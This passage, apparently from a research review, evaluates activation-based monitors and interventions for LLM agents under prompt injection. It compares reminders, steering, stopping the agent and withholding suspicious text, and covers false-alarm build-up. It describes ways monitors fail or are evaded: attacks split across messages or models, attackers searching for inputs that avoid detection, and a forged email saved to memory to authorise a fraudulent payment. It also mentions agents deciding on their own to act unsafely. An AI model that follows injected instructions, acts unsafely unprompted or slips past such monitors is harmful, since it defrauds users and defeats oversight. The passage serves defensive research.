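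DART was much weaker when nobody had attacked the agent. Its AUROC was at most 0.71 on tasks where the agent itself decided to act unsafely. The agent with the cabinet had received no malicious instructions, so DART would probably have been little help there.

### Why use a reminder when steering can do better?

Wang and colleagues could have steered along the direction they already had. Their appendix compares the options on 111 runs in which agents from three models had obeyed an injected instruction. They went back to the point just before the harmful action, intervened, and let the agent continue. An intervention succeeded if the agent dropped the attacker's action and kept working on the user's task.

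A one-line reminder succeeded in 52% of cases on Qwen3-14B, 47% on Qwen3-32B and 20% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers first compared it with adding trained vectors to the end of the prompt, a method that did much worse and worked about as well with a random direction. On this evidence they call the reminder the most effective option, but the comparison says little about steering the activations directly. They tested that separately on 37 cases with Qwen3-14B, using

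$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot u - \mu)\,u$$

where $\mu$ is the average projection in clean runs. If an activation has a projection of 10 and $\mu$ is 2, a strength of 1 moves the projection to 2, and a strength of 2 moves it to −6, well past normal.

At a middle layer with a strength of 2, steering succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for the reminder. With strengths of 1 or less, it succeeded in at most 16%. Steering almost never worked near the end of the network, even though the harmful and clean activations were farthest apart there, apparently because the model's action was already determined.

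Wang and colleagues still prefer the reminder. They argue that nobody has a procedure for choosing the layer and strength in advance, that steering doesn't use DART's finding about which segment caused the alarm, and that it leaves no trace in the transcript for reviewers. The first argument is the strongest, because a setting slightly off the best one can be nearly useless. The last is weaker, because the steering program could easily keep a log. But a log helps only people who can read it, and Anthropic's plan to steer Fable 5 without telling its users shows why visibility matters.

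Preferring a reminder also fits the advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, December 2025) to try simple methods first and judge them on concrete tasks. Steering has beaten the reminder here on one model, by about six cases out of 37, which justifies more testing but not yet switching to steering.

The reminder can make attacks more likely to succeed, because it quotes the suspicious text and a weak model may follow the quotation as a new instruction. In one set of 15 data-stealing attacks, the reminder raised the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. The table compares the possible responses on flagged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of user tasks that the agent completed.

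| Response to an alarm | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% / 31% | 45% / 57% | 62% / 45% |
| Stop the agent | 0% / 14% | 0% / 12% | 0% / 12% |
| Add a reminder | 29% / 37% | 5% / 45% | 0% / 38% |
| Withhold the suspicious text | 0% / 29% | 5% / 24% | 3% / 28% |

Stopping the agent is the safest response, but it usually loses the most useful work. For the two larger models, the reminder prevented nearly all the attacks while keeping most of the useful work. For the smallest model, withholding the text was clearly better. But withholding doesn't help when a user splits a harmful task across several messages, because the remaining messages still contain the request. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the reminder on known attacks before deployment and using another response if the reminder makes things worse.

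A general reminder may not need a detector to trigger it. With a reminder added to 32 clean contexts, the Qwen3-14B agent still made a tool call every time and chose the same tool function in 94% of cases. Any system that reads activations to decide when to warn an agent should therefore have to outperform a constant warning.

### How false alarms build up

Suppose a monitor checks an agent at every turn. If each harmless turn triggers an alarm with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ turns is

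$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, 28% of harmless runs as long as AgentDecept's 16 turns would set off an alarm. To limit this to 1% of harmless runs, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% per turn for 16-turn runs and 0.003% for 300-turn runs. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster, so fewer runs would be affected.

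DART's threshold avoids part of this problem because it comes from the scores of whole benign runs, but it still depends on the length of those runs. Runs on ASEval had about seven segments on average, and MT-AgentRisk conversations had about three turns. If an agent works for 300 steps, the total has many more chances to cross the same threshold, so the operator would have to calibrate on runs of similar length.

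Suppose an operator handles 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are attacks. If DART performed as it did on MT-AgentRisk, it would flag all 10 attacks and about 1,200 harmless runs. Since the reminder is an instruction to refuse, the agent would refuse many of these harmless requests. A second, slower classifier could check the flagged runs first, as in the cascades that protect chatbots, but the agent would have to wait for the result before acting.

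### Closed models, updates and memory

All five studies used open models. A company that uses Gemini or Claude through an API can't read or change the activations, so it has to rely on whatever monitoring Google or Anthropic provides. The company could replay the transcript through an open model, as in AgentDecept, but this would monitor only the text.

Even with full access, an operator can reuse little from one model on another. Gong and colleagues' vector worked at layer 24 in Qwen3-8B and layer 34 in Qwen3-14B. In Agent MechSuits, the average steering strength was 1.6 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. DART needs a new direction for each model. An update to the same model may change less, but the operator still has to recheck the direction, layer and threshold on new examples of harmful and harmless runs. Signals can also weaken when developers train a model against them or attackers search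 for inputs that avoid them.

Many agents consist of several models. One might plan the work, another write the code and a third summarise the results. A steering vector from the planner has no meaning in the coder's activations, and a harmful plan may be divided among the models so that no single model's activations contain all of it. Text is easier to pass between models, so a written warning about the planner's request can reach the coder even if the two models come from different companies.

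Memory outside the model causes a similar break. Suppose an agent reads a forged email on Monday, saves a note that a customer has approved a payment, and opens the note in a new conversation on Friday. DART restarts its total from the system prompt, so the total no longer includes the shift caused by the email. The activations may look the same as they would after a real approval, because the note contains the same words. The operator needs a record of where the note came from to catch the fraud.
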